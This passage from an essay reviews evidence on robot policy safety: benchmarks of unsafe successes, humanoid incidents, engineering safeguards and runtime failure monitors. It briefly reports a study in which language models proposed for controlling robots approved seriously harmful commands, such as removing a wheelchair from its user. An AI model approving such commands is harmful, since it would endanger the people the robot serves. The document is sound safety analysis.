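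There may be very little time to react to an impact. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured contact forces in simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. When a force exceeded the paper's limit, it typically stayed above it for 200 milliseconds or less, with little gradual build-up beforehand, so a bystander would have trouble pressing a stop button in time.

A robot can also fall on someone. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and a safety engineer quoted in Mint's report warns that one "can fall over and crush you". The founder of Cobot says in the same report that the risks need to be kept in perspective. His company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have limited grip strength, so the same faulty policy could do much less damage in one of them.

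Other injuries come from what the robot is handling. A dropped glass leaves shards on the floor after the arm has stopped, and a tilted pan spills oil. Suh and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera of a simulated arm just after its gripper had closed on an object. NVIDIA's GR00T policy then dropped the object in 6.7% of runs, compared with 2.0% when the camera worked. A version trained without data on the arm's joint positions dropped it in 42.7% of runs.

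The robot may also bring the wrong object, like the policy that picked up the soup instead of the butter. If the objects were bottles of medicine, the same mistake could poison someone. A limit on force or speed would not prevent this, because the robot could bring the wrong bottle slowly and gently. The person might not become ill until hours later.

A robot can cause harm by correctly carrying out an instruction. The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) describes a King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University study of language models proposed for controlling robots. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and the models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Because a robot that does this has succeeded at its task, testing it under different lighting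 or with a tilted camera would not reveal the problem.

### Household plans that succeed unsafely

Several benchmarks now count unsafe behaviour as well as success. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests robot planning in simulated homes, using 161 scenarios that contain 388 safety risks. A vision-language model looks at pictures of the scene and chooses from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cupboard or placing one object on another. The simulator carries out the skills, so failures result from the plan rather than the arm's inaccuracy.

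Each risk has a condition and a time when the software checks it. The robot has to wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it. If the robot turns on a stove, it has to turn the stove off afterwards. Checking only the final scene would miss a robot that put the apple on the dirty plate and wiped the plate later.

When given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so more than half of its successes were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest safe success rate of the 16 models, at 42.5%. The models were much better at removing a risk they had created than at taking precautions. GPT-4o met 81.5% of the safety conditions that applied after a risky step, but only 16.7% of those that applied before one.

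Lu and colleagues then told the models to list the risks before planning. GPT-4o's success rate fell to 53.8%, while its safe success rate stayed at 33.8%. The extra reasoning mostly turned unsafe successes into failures, so safety improved even though the success rate fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited more. Its safe success rate rose to 52.5%, and its overall success rate fell only slightly.

GPT-4o completed 67.5% of the tasks safely when it was given the exact safety conditions. It could follow most of the rules but often failed to notice when one applied. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current planners. The simulated homes also have no people moving about, which leaves out many of the ways a kitchen becomes dangerous.

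### Unsafe movements in VLAs

SafeVLA-Bench applies a similar idea to movements. Fan and colleagues recorded forces, joint torques and object positions while 24 VLA policies attempted unmodified tasks from LIBERO and the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa-365. They checked each run against up to eight rules. One limits contact force to 200 newtons, another forbids moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, and a third forbids tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. The software skips a rule when the task requires breaking it. For example, it allows tilting when the robot has to put a bottle in a wine rack.

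The table shows some of the results in per cent. A run counts as safe if it breaks no applicable rule.

| Benchmark | Model | Success | Safe runs | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | OpenVLA | 69.4 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 96.6 | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8 | 80.1 | 18.1 |
| RoboCasa-365 | π0.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 19.8 |
| RoboCasa-365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9 | 50.1 | 37.7 |

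All 15 policies that succeeded on more than 90% of LIBERO tasks broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In a pooled set of 18,000 runs, 58% of failures and 22% of successes were unsafe. But far fewer runs failed than succeeded. The published figures imply about 1,700 unsafe failures, compared with 3,324 unsafe successes. The original benchmarks would have counted about two thirds of the unsafe runs as successes.

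The percentages of unsafe runs measure careless handling better than they measure the chance of injury. "Unsafe" is broad enough to include nudging a bowl by 6 millimetres, which hurts nobody, and the scenes contain no people. In one task that involves taking an object out of a drawer, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule. The simulator also smooths out brief impacts, so its force readings may be wrong. In a small trial on a physical SO-101 arm, which checked only two kinds of rule, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

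For ForesightSafety-VLA, Lyu and colleagues built 66 simulated tasks with deliberate hazards, such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps, and recorded whether each run crossed a safety limit. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome. RDT and DP generate movements by diffusion, which refines random numbers into an action. ACT is a smaller imitation-learning policy.

| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
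|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| DP | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |

Unsafe runs made up 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures and 54% of ACT's. The weaker policies did not fail through inaction. Safe success rates were lowest for hazards involving heat or electricity, at 35% for OpenVLA-OFT and 12% for ACT.

Making robots better at their tasks may not be enough to make them safer. In Fan and colleagues' kitchen results, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9% among five policies tested from the same starting conditions, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that more capable policies are generally safer, but the kitchen results suggest that this does not hold everywhere. Better skill may remove the clumsiest errors without making a policy careful, since most training does nothing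 to discourage touching other things.

Developers can train robots to avoid unsafe behavior. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning with a limit on accumulated safety violations. According to Fan and colleagues, this training takes place in a purpose-built simulated environment, Safety-CHORES, so SafeVLA's safety scores are hard to compare with results elsewhere. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training discourages violations but does not enforce a boundary while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which trains a policy to recover when it approaches an unsafe state, reports a 57% average reduction in accumulated safety cost across five benchmarks and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. Even with a large average reduction, a few severe violations could remain.

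Fan and colleagues also trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones. On one LIBERO suite, this raised the average share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. At least some unsafe behaviour in familiar conditions therefore comes from a gap in training that developers can narrow.

Mobile robots have a similar problem. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested six published agents that follow directions in everyday language through simulated buildings. The agents hit obstacles in 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful runs. The usual simulator settings let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. When obstacles blocked the agents instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so the usual settings had hidden collisions and inflated success rates.

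Few benchmarks include people, even in part. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include 15 tasks, out of 75 simulated ones, that require moving around human hands holding objects, and another 15 that involve interacting with a stand-in for a person. In some tasks the hands move during the run. They found that training on more varied demonstrations led to safer movements, but the policies still had trouble completing the tasks.

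### Do robots stall or strike when conditions change?

Brittleness is a safety problem only if changed conditions produce more dangerous runs, not just more unfinished tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), argues that errors build up over a sequence of movements, which makes robustness "safety-critical rather than merely a performance concern". This is plausible, but researchers have hardly measured it. The main results on LIBERO-Plus and similar benchmarks are success rates, while SafeVLA-Bench measures safety without changing the conditions.

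Combining the two kinds of result gives a rough estimate. Suppose a change in conditions lowers a policy's success rate from 97% to 60%, and that 22% of successes and 58% of failures are unsafe both before and after the change, as in Fan and colleagues' pooled runs. The share of unsafe runs would rise from 23% to 36%. However, many of the failures in that pool came from difficult kitchen tasks, and the change could also alter how the policy fails.

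Suh and colleagues show how much the type of failure can vary. They either blacked out one of a simulated arm's two cameras or froze it, so that the policy kept receiving the same image. The table shows the results for π0.5, as a percentage of runs, when the fault began at the start of the run.

| Fault | Success | Moved another object over 2 cm | Sustained force above 100 N | Exceeded a joint speed limit |
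|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Main camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Main camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

When the wrist camera's image was black, π0.5 usually failed without doing much damage. It touched other objects in 1.4% of time steps, slightly less than the 2.0% with working cameras. When the image froze, it touched them in 19.5% of time steps. Its commands stayed close to normal for the first 20 steps after the freeze, but by steps 50 to 79 their directions were largely unrelated to those of normal commands.

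A version of GR00T without information about its own joints never succeeded, whether the wrist camera was black or frozen. With the black camera, it exceeded a speed limit in 18.0% of runs and never applied sustained high force. With the frozen camera, it exceeded a speed limit in 90.0% of runs and applied sustained high force in 33.3%.

Making a policy more successful under these faults did not always make it safer. Suh and colleagues trained policies with blacked-out cameras and, separately, replaced the faulty visual input with a substitute. Both methods raised success in some conditions but could also cause more unintended contact or more disturbance to nearby objects. A developer who checks only the success rate could miss these effects.

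On a physical WidowX arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with working cameras and in nine of ten with the main camera blacked out. In two of those nine successes, the arm touched something it should not have. The physical trials did not consistently reproduce another effect seen in simulation, in which a frozen camera brought the joints closer to their limits.

A dead or frozen camera is a more drastic change than a new lamp. The closest evidence on ordinary changes comes from ForesightSafety-VLA (Lyu et al.), which tested five policies on ten of its scenarios under progressively worse visual conditions. Accumulated risk, a measure that rises as a robot gets too close to a hazard, began to increase before safe success collapsed. The physical scene stayed the same, so the extra risk came from the policy's response to the changed visual input. Layout changes reduced safety further,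 but they also added hazards and narrowed gaps, which made the task itself more dangerous.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) gives less direct evidence. After a camera change before the run, π0.5 failed 487 times, but the arm still got close to the object in 384 of those failures. X-VLA got close in 471 of its 987 failures. A robot that fails near its target has more chances to knock something over or hit a hand reaching for the same object, though getting close does not mean it hit anything.

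None of these studies puts a person, or a dummy with force sensors, near a physical robot while several ordinary conditions change at once. Recording contact is also harder outside a simulator. Suh and colleagues relied on operators' notes, and monitoring software is not yet a good substitute. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models could recognise a collision or warn of one about to happen. The best score was 56% on a scale where 100% means no missed cases and no false alarms.

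The evidence therefore supports the third premise as a claim about what can happen. It also shows that some changes in a robot's input make its failures much more violent. It does not establish how often a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would fail dangerously, and we cannot infer that from the robot's success rate.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the incidents that drew public attention involved humanoids at shows or in shops. The Wall Street Journal report in Mint mentions two from before mid-2026: a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China, and one that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. It does not identify what was controlling either robot. A scripted routine is a likely explanation for the kick, because shows often use them and they would continue even if a child stepped too close.

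A robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration reported in September 2026. According to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article that cites Reuters, the kick knocked a remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt. The remote suggests that a person had some control over the robot, though perhaps only enough to start or stop a routine.

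The same article describes a humanoid in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. A customer pushed it, and it moved towards him and made kicking motions until staff intervened. Adevărul says the robot may have been following a programmed response, reacting to its contact sensors or being operated remotely, and notes that the video does not show that it decided to attack.

At the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing, a humanoid robot lost its remote connection, fell on its back and began to jerk. Mala Bhargava, a columnist for Mint (2026), writes that technicians had to pin it down to switch it off. The lost connection seems to have contributed, but it is unclear from her account whether a learned policy, a script or a remote operator produced the movements.

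Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure, filed a whistleblower suit against the company in November 2025, alleging that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. His complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The case does not concern an injury, and the refrigerator allegation does not establish whether a learned policy was controlling the robot.

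These incidents show that people with no training in working around machinery already stand within reach of humanoids. None is a documented case of a VLA hurting someone because its surroundings had changed. A scripted kick that hits a child is a failure to keep people at a distance, and testing a learned policy under new lighting would not have prevented it.

Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of nobody the robots had seriously hurt or killed. That is reassuring about the machines in use so far, but humanoids are still rare, and most have been in service only a short time.

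Suppose humanoids had worked near people for a combined 10,000 years without a serious injury. If the true rate were r serious injuries per robot per year, the probability of seeing none would be

P(0) = e^(−10,000r)

The chance of seeing no serious injuries falls to 5% when r, the yearly rate of serious injuries per robot, is about 0.0003. A record with no serious injuries would therefore be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one serious injury for every 3,300 years of robot operation. Morgan Stanley researchers project a billion humanoids by 2050, and at that rate they would seriously injure about 300,000 people a year.

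The real rate could be far lower, and the assumed 10,000 years near people may be too high. Some humanoids already at work have little contact with people. For example, the company Agility has humanoids in an auto-parts factory that work inside a Plexiglas cage.

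## Whether safeguards outside the model are enough

The Plexiglas around Agility's humanoids protects factory workers however often the robots fail at their tasks. Safeguards like this are the basis for the strongest objection to the argument for testing. A critic can accept that policies are brittle and that a failing robot can injure someone, but deny that a brittle policy makes a robot dangerous, because separate mechanisms can stop the robot from hurting anyone whatever the policy does. If the critic is right, the fourth premise is false, and brittleness is a matter for the robot's maker and its customers.

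Lifts have worked on this principle for more than a century. A mechanical brake grips the rails if the car descends too fast, and a lock keeps the doors shut between floors, so passengers don't have to trust the software that chooses the next floor.

### The case as safety engineers make it

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that assigns protection to separate, verified mechanisms. Engineers list the hazards, such as an arm striking a person, and define a safety function for each, with a trigger, a response and a time limit. For example, if someone comes within 1.3 metres, the arm must stop within half a second. A separate controller carries out the function. The engineers assume that the policy could send any command at any moment, so they don't need to know what it has learned or how it will behave in a new kitchen.

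Anyone relying on a safeguard outside the model needs to know how often that safeguard might fail. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Agility added a safety controller to its Digit humanoid that meets "performance level d". On the scale engineers use for machinery, this means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. One robot would have to run for 114 years to reach a million hours, so nobody could show such a low rate for a learned policy just by running it and counting its failures.

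The formula for contacts between a robot and a person can include the safeguards:

contacts per day = n × h × e × (1 − a) × q

The new term, q, is the chance that the safeguards fail to prevent the contact. The other terms keep their earlier meanings. In the invented example of a kitchen with a child, the robot hit someone every 133 days. Safeguards that miss one dangerous movement in 100 would lengthen that interval to about 36 years. If unfamiliar conditions then made dangerous movements four times as common, the interval would fall to about nine years, which is still far longer than 133 days.

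Engineers can therefore make up for a brittle policy by lowering q, as long as q stays low when conditions change. Suppose the dim light that causes the policy to make mistakes also keeps the safety sensors from detecting people, and q rises to one in ten. The robot would then hit someone every 11 months. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and much of the dispute over the fourth premise is about how often it happens.

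### Stops and distances

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A protective stop happens automatically when a sensor or controller detects that the robot has passed a limit. This happened in the *SentryVLA* trials when π0 kept driving a UR5 arm near the edge of its workspace. The arm's safety system needed no information about π0 or why it failed.

An emergency stop button works only if somebody is watching, can reach it and presses it in time, so it offers little protection against a brief first impact.

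A Category 0 stop cuts power to the robot's motors immediately, while a Category 1 stop keeps them powered until the robot has braked to a standstill, then cuts the power. Both rely on the robot being safe once it is still and unpowered, which is usually true of an arm bolted to a bench.

Speed and separation monitoring lets people and robots share a floor without a fence. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the robot before the gap becomes too small. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, a speed engineers commonly assume, and the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to brake.

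1. In the half second before the arm is still, the person covers 0.80 metres.
2. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it begins to brake.
3. It covers another 0.20 metres while braking at a steady rate.
4. The engineers add 0.20 metres for errors in the sensors' measurements.

The arm must therefore begin its stop when the person is 1.30 metres away. In general, with v for the speeds of the person and the robot, t for the reaction and braking times, and m for the margin,

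distance = v_person × (t_react + t_brake) + v_robot × t_react + ½ × v_robot × t_brake + m

The table applies the formula to four cases, again with invented inputs.

| Robot | Speed towards person | Reaction time | Braking time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at full speed | 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 1.30 m |
| Same arm, slowed down | 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.56 m |
| Same arm, if the stop had to wait for a one-second action chunk | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.4 s | 3.64 m |
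| Walking robot that brakes gently to keep its balance | 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.2 s | 2.98 m |

This safeguard protects well against brittleness because its formula does not include the policy's success rate. The action-chunk case shows why the stop has to bypass the policy. In a kitchen three metres wide, however, the walking robot could hardly ever move at full speed with someone in the room.

The calculation assumes that the sensors detect everyone in time, including a child who comes out from behind a counter half a metre away. It also assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second and that the robot brakes as well with a full load as it did when the engineers measured it.

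### Limits on force and altered commands

Where contact is likely, engineers limit how hard the robot can press. They set separate limits for brief impacts and sustained clamping, and for different parts of the body, because a force that a thigh tolerates could damage a face. Pressure matters as much as force. A push of 100 newtons produces 2 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 50 square centimetres, but 2,000 through a knife edge touching 0.05 square centimetres of skin. To set a force limit, engineers therefore need to know the shape of whatever will touch the person, but a general-purpose robot picks up whatever its task requires.

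A safety filter checks each command on its way from the policy to the motors and changes those that would break a rule. In one common design, engineers define a quantity b that must not fall below zero, such as the distance between the robot's hand and a person minus a minimum of 10 centimetres. The filter then looks for the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −k × b

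If the person is stationary, this lets the hand approach at no more than k times the remaining gap, b. If k is 2 per second and the hand is 30 centimetres away, b is 0.2 metres and the limit is 0.4 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.6 metres per second, the speed is reduced to 0.4. At 15 centimetres the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres the hand can't come any closer.

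Unlike safety training, a safety filter enforces a boundary while the robot is running, but it needs accurate information about where the person is and how the robot will respond to a command. It also needs at least one safe command to choose from, and there may be none if someone lunges at the arm faster than it can retreat. A filter can also make a brittle policy fail more often, because it may push the arm away from every path in the demonstrations. Those extra failures may be acceptable if the filter prevents a collision, but getting stuck can itself be dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

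In Suh and colleagues' tests with frozen cameras, π0.5 moved fast and forcefully and knocked objects out of place. A controller that limited speed and force would address the fast, forceful movements without having to detect the frozen camera. It would do less to protect the objects, since it takes little force to push a glass off a counter.

### Agility's and Nvidia's systems

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* acknowledges that the third-generation Digit's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. The company later added a safety controller, a Category 1 stop and a communication protocol that protects safety signals on the robot's network. These additions didn't make Digit suitable for work among people. Agility's Melonee Wise told Tech Briefs that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can work safely near people without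 a barrier.

In September 2026 Agility announced Digit 5, which it designed for that purpose. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. When the person is farther away, it can move aside or stand still. The Turkish newspaper article *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* (Türkiye Gazetesi) adds that Digit 5 can slow down or cut its motors, and that it warns people of its next move with lights and sounds. The article lists cameras, depth sensors and an independent safety control unit among its components.

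Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, contrasts these graded responses with a switch that shuts the robot down and requires a restart. He would not say exactly which sensors the robot uses, only that they are a few different vision-based types, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Agility plans to give its first customers access in the first half of 2027. The available accounts of how well the system works come from Agility, and none includes the rate at which it fails to detect people.

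Digit 5 runs its safety software on Nvidia's IGX Thor computer, with software from Halos for Robotics. According to Knutsson's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*, Halos combines computing hardware, safety software, sensor data, safety applications and inspection. Nvidia's Amit Goel describes the design in Mint as a "safety brain" alongside a "functional brain". The safety system checks sensor data for possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working.

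Goel says the two parts "need to talk to each other often and with much higher context". This could avoid many needless stops, but it could also weaken the separation that the critic's objection depends on. If the policy mistakes a crouching worker for a box and the safety system accepts that label, the same error makes both fail. Engineers could avoid this by letting information from the policy make the safety system more cautious but never less.

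Detecting people raises a similar problem. A simple laser scanner stops a robot for anything within range, without distinguishing a person from a pillar. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Agility's robots, the interviewee says that a humanoid in an aisle must recognise that "I'm a human, not a stone pillar" before it powers off parts of itself. The robot can then work near pillars, but its safety function includes recognising people in camera images, which may become harder under the same changes in lighting and background that make policies less reliable. Performance level d describes failures of the safety control system, so it does not measure how often the cameras will miss a person kneeling behind a rack.

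Sensors around the workspace can reduce this shared weakness. Mint reports that Fort Robotics makes controllers and software that combine information from several sources, including devices outside the robot. A ceiling camera can see a person behind a shelf that blocks the robot's view, but few families would install one in every room.

Even a reliable safeguard will sometimes fail if a policy calls on it often enough. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decisions. iMerit has a commercial interest in persuading developers to collect more data. A safety engineer could also reply that the safeguard exists for exactly that situation. But in the formula above, contacts rise in proportion to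 h, the share of attempts with a dangerous movement, for any q above zero, so the policy still matters unless q is extremely small.

### A robot that falls when it loses power

A standing humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts their power. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to Türkiye Gazetesi. If it toppled like a stiff, uniform pole, it would release about 1,100 joules and its head would hit the floor at around 7 metres per second. By comparison, five kilograms of robot arm moving at 1 metre per second carries 2.5 joules. A real humanoid would probably crumple and soften the impact, but anyone within about 1.8 metres could be in its path.

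This is why Digit's emergency stop is a Category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop "without falling over". Sitting down adds protection because the robot then has less far to fall. However, both responses need working motors, a charged battery and software that can keep the robot balanced. A humanoid's safety function therefore has to keep the most complicated part of the machine running for another second or two, whereas a Category 0 stop on an arm only has to interrupt the machine.

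Neura Robotics has tried to plan for falls its robot can't prevent. Its founder says in Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the company's 176-pound (80-kilogram) humanoid will try to recover and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics in the base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder says, "It will not fall." Robots built this way can't climb stairs, but for a warehouse the design makes the critic's case much stronger.

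Safeguards outside the model could still be enough for a legged robot, because the software that keeps it balanced need not be the learned policy that decides what to do with the boxes. Engineers could test the balance software separately, to the same standard as any other safety function. But if the policy chooses the robot's posture, it still affects whether the robot can stop safely. A Digit 5 leaning over a shelf with a 23-kilogram load may be unable to sit down as safely as one standing upright with empty hands. Engineers must either restrict the postures the policy can choose or show that the robot can stop safely from all of them.

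### A task that requires touch

A robot cannot help someone out of bed if it must keep its distance or stop whenever it detects a person. Limits on force and speed are still possible, but the robot may have to support half the weight of a 70-kilogram person, or about 340 newtons, which is well above the 200-newton limit in Fan and colleagues' benchmark.

A lower force limit might make the robot useless, or create a different danger by causing it to let go of someone who is halfway to standing. A higher limit allows enough force to injure a wrist. The same 340 newtons may be safe when spread across a person's back and harmful against the ribs, or safe until the person tries to pull away. The robot's policy has to determine where to hold, when to lift and how to respond to a cry of pain.

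Gentler tasks are easier to make safe. A robot that hands someone a cup or wipes their arm needs little force, so a strict force limit can prevent most serious injuries even if the policy outputs unsafe actions. Digit 5 avoids the problem by moving away from people, which works in a warehouse but not for a robot that has to lift someone.

### A harm that depends on meaning

A robot told to pour a drink might fill a cup with bleach instead of water. Limits on distance, speed and force would not prevent this or stop the robot from bringing someone the wrong medicine.

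A safety filter could stop a robot from putting bleach in a cup only if it had a rule against it and could tell which bottle held the bleach. Engineers can write such rules one at a time, but the danger depends on what is combined. Using bleach in a bucket is ordinary cleaning, but mixing it with another cleaning product can release poisonous gas. Putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove would need its own rule. A vision-language model could judge each situation more flexibly, but it would also be a learned system, and someone would have to establish how reliable it is in unfamiliar conditions.

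Some safeguards require no knowledge of the policy. The owner can lock the bleach away, or the maker can limit the robot to objects on an approved list. Like a cage, both measures keep the hazard out of the robot's reach, but they also make the robot less general. A robot that cleans bathrooms, for example, will probably need access to the cupboard where the bleach is kept.

### How a runtime monitor sets off an alarm

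A runtime monitor watches a policy during operation and stops it or calls for help when failure looks likely. It could in principle deal with hazards that distance and force limits miss. Most policies have no usable measure of their own uncertainty, so developers must find other signs of failure.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a VLA's internal features, the long list of numbers in its final layer just before it produces a movement. Its developers ran policies on several tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They then trained a small network, g, to turn the features eₜ at each step into a number between 0 and 1. In one version, the monitor adds up these numbers as the run proceeds:

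sₜ = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(eₜ)

Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The monitor raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The calculation takes less than a millisecond, so it hardly slows the robot.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from examples. Suppose the developers set aside 19 successful runs and want at most 10% of future successful runs to cause a false alarm.

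1. They use separate successful runs to find the usual score at each moment.
2. For each of the 19 runs, they record the largest amount by which its score rose above the usual one at any moment.
3. They sort the 19 amounts and choose the 18th smallest.
4. The threshold at each moment is the usual score plus that amount.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It causes an alarm only if it lands in one of the top two, a 2 in 20 (10%) chance. *SAFE* adjusts the width of the margin over time, but the principle is the same.

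The guarantee holds however the policy works, as long as the new run and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kitchen can break this assumption. If unfamiliar wallpaper raises the scores of successful runs as well as failed ones, half of the successes might trigger alarms. If it lowers the scores, the monitor may miss failures.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so even in familiar conditions the monitor is not guaranteed to catch any particular share of failures. Agia's thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, acknowledges this limitation for its own monitor and explains that guaranteeing a detection rate would require calibration on failed runs too.

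### Detection and false-alarm rates

*SAFE* reports the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect monitor would give 100%. The table shows results for the version described above, on new runs of the tasks used to train the monitor and on tasks left out of training. The Franka is a physical arm.

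| Policy and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka | 86.8 | 64.2 |

On the physical robot, the monitor did well on familiar tasks but only moderately better than chance on new ones. It still beat every alternative in that test. A score based on the probabilities that π0-FAST assigned to its own outputs reached 48.6% on new tasks, which is no better than chance.

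The false-alarm guarantee weakened, as the theory predicts, when *SAFE* tested thresholds set on familiar tasks on new ones. On three of five benchmarks, successful runs caused more false alarms than the chosen rate allowed.

With π0-FAST on LIBERO, the monitor flagged 40% of the failures after just one step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the monitor must have detected something in the starting scene or the task. Such early alarms could be useful, since declining a task before moving is safer than stopping halfway.

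Agia's monitor, Sentinel, has two parts. The first, a consistency check, detects erratic behaviour by sampling many possible action chunks at successive moments and measuring how much their overlapping portions differ. The second uses a vision-language model to judge from video of the run whether the robot is making progress. In a simulated task of closing a box, the consistency check alone caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. In tests where the policy's failures were mostly steady rather than erratic, the consistency check caught only 44% of them. Adding the video check raised this to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

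On a physical robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Detection took 9.6 seconds on average, soon enough to limit the damage from a robot that has strayed from its task but far too late to prevent an impact.

These experiments used smaller diffusion policies, and the consistency check has not transferred reliably to VLAs. *SAFE* tested the check in simulation with ten sampled chunks instead of the original 256. On new tasks, the check scored 85.3% with π0-FAST but 47.9% with π0. A simplified version, which is fast enough for a physical robot because it needs only one sample, scored 38.0% on the Franka's new tasks.

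Agia's results also show that unfamiliar conditions are a poor predictor of failure. Three other monitors raised an alarm when the camera images, or the policy's internal summary of them, differed from those in earlier successful runs. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, all three flagged every run, including the 41% that succeeded, and an owner would soon switch off a monitor that raised so many false alarms.

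*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the *SAFE* method works when conditions change. The physical trials involved new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. The researchers also trained and calibrated a second version on runs with reworded instructions and visual changes such as extra objects. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect monitor would score 1.

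| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE* method | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Version trained on changes | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the physical robot, the original method scored below a monitor that always raises an alarm. The comparison is somewhat unfair because about 60% of the physical runs failed, which favours constant alarms, and because the scores are averages over many thresholds, including some nobody would choose. Still, the original method's score with π0 fell far enough to make it a doubtful safeguard in unfamiliar conditions. Training on changed conditions helped with all four policies and settings, though the score with π0 on the physical robot remained below 0.73.

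Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee and may do worse under changes outside its training data. In simulation, the method worked best when that data included both visual changes and reworded instructions. To build a better monitor, developers therefore have to run the policy under varied conditions and record where it fails, so relying on monitors instead of robustness tests would still leave them doing much of the same work.

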